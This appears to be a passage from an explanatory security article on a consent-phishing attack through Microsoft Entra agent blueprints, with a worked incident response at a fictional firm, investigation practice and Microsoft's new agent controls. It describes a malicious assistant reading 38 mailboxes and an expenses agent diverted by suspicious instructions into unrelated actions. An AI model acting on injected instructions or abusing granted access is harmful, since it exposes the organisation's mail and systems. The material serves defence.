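If Halden disables or deletes one agent identity, the blueprint principal remains, and the attacker's program can use it to create a replacement. Deleted agents count towards the blueprint's limit for 30 days, so Halden could in theory exhaust that limit, but only after 250 rounds of deletion and replacement.

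Disabling the blueprint stops all its agents from authenticating, according to Microsoft. This is the better first step because it is quick and keeps the evidence. Microsoft has also added a "Disable in all tenants" option for blueprints that work across organisations. A legitimate supplier whose credential had leaked could use it to protect every customer at once. In BluePhishing the attacker owns the blueprint, so each victim has to disable it in its own tenant.

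Deleting the blueprint principal also removes its agents. Microsoft describes this as a soft deletion, which an administrator can reverse for 30 days. The admin centre has no button for deleting the principal, so someone has to use Microsoft Graph or PowerShell. Microsoft lists Cloud Application Administrator as the role needed, but Compass Security found in June that holders of this role could not control agent objects. A company should find out which of its accounts can delete a blueprint principal before it needs to delete one.

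### From first alert to full removal

Suppose Jonas approves the false correspondence assistant at 10:05 and gives it permission to read every mailbox. At 10:12, an alert about a new blueprint principal reaches Ines, who works in Halden's security team. The record lists Jonas as the approver. Ines phones him and learns that the link came in a chat message from someone who claimed to work for a software supplier. She calls the supplier on a number from an old invoice, and nobody there knows about the message.

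At 10:25, Ines opens the blueprint principal's page, which lists two linked agents and the permission to read mail. She disables the blueprint. This stops the agents from getting new tokens, but the tokens they already have may work for several more minutes.

Ines writes down the identifiers of the blueprint and both agents and looks up their sponsor, Halden's head of finance, who has never heard of the assistant. Ines warns the other three administrators, since the attacker may have written to them too.

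That afternoon, the mail records show that the agents opened 38 mailboxes. One contained a password for a timber merchant's ordering site, so Halden changes that password. Ines also looks for agent user accounts, new role assignments and secrets that the agents might have added to Halden's existing apps. The permission to read mail would not have allowed any of these, but another approval might have.

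On Wednesday, a colleague with the right role deletes the blueprint principal through PowerShell. Entra ID removes the agents in a separate step, so Ines checks later that both are gone. She reports the blueprint's identifier to Microsoft. The principal stays in the recycle bin for 30 days because Microsoft does not let anyone permanently delete it sooner.

Removing the principal doesn't prevent another administrator from following the same link later and approving the blueprint again.

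### Practising an investigation

Few security teams have investigated an agent, and they would do better to learn how before an incident. They could practice with Red Canary's published examples, though these involve a fictional company, Contoso, and are not evidence of real attacks. To practice for the theft of an owner's account, as in Compass Security's takeover test, a team could start from one suspicious agent, trace it to its blueprint principal, list the owners of both and check whether any of those accounts shows signs of a break-in.

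Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the last part of Red Canary's series, covers assistive agents, which act on behalf of a signed-in user. Investigators have to establish which user the agent was acting for, because that determines what it could read.

### Microsoft's October 2026 additions

On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced more controls for agents. The Indian Express links these controls to Microsoft 365 E7 and Project Perception, a security system that uses AI agents. Project Perception had entered public preview by early August, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026).

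Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes three additions. Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the access it needs for an approved task, and only while the task lasts. Dynamic Agent Risk continuously updates an estimate of how dangerous an agent's behaviour has become. Dynamic Conditional Access uses that estimate to restrict the agent step by step, instead of simply blocking it as the current control does. In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expenses encounters suspicious instructions and tries to do something unrelated. It then loses the right to approve expenses but can still review them.

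The news reports give no dates for when customers can use these three controls, so a company should not count on them yet. The controls also address a somewhat different problem. Microsoft calls agents "your newest insiders", and the expenses example concerns a legitimate agent that strays from its job. A malicious assistant that requested permission to read correspondence and then read it would not be straying. Dynamic Permissions could still help, because its policies prevent an agent from getting authority that its user lacks.

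Other new controls were still in preview in early November. One lets a company require sponsors to reconfirm periodically that they still need an agent. This could expose a BluePhishing attack, though perhaps months too late, because the request might reach a sponsor who had never heard of the agent. Another disables agents after 90 days without activity and deletes them after 455. It should help with forgotten agents, but an attacker can avoid it by using the malicious agent occasionally.

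### The cost of strict approval

Strict approval can slow useful work or drive employees to unchecked tools. In 2020, Microsoft called blocking employees' consent a "drastic step" that harms productivity, according to a 2021 KrebsOnSecurity article. Microsoft now warns that teams barred from using agent identities may build agents as ordinary apps, which are harder to recognise. An employee who can't add an assistant could also paste company mail into a personal chatbot account, where Halden would have no logs and no way to disable anything.

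Microsoft has since made its default stricter, which suggests that it now sees more danger in the open setting. The Hacker News adds that employees see so many consent pages that they accept them by instinct. If so, employees may think more about each page if their company shows them fewer, though the article gives no measurements.

Much of the policy's downside depends on how quickly Halden answers requests. If it received five requests a week and spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take 130 hours a year. It could reduce that time by publishing a list of agents it has already approved and letting employees accept low-impact requests themselves. If Marta has to wait three weeks for an answer instead of a day, she may well find her own tool, in which case the policy will have made Halden less safe. There seem to be no figures for how often this happens, so Halden would have to ask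 the people it refuses what they used instead.
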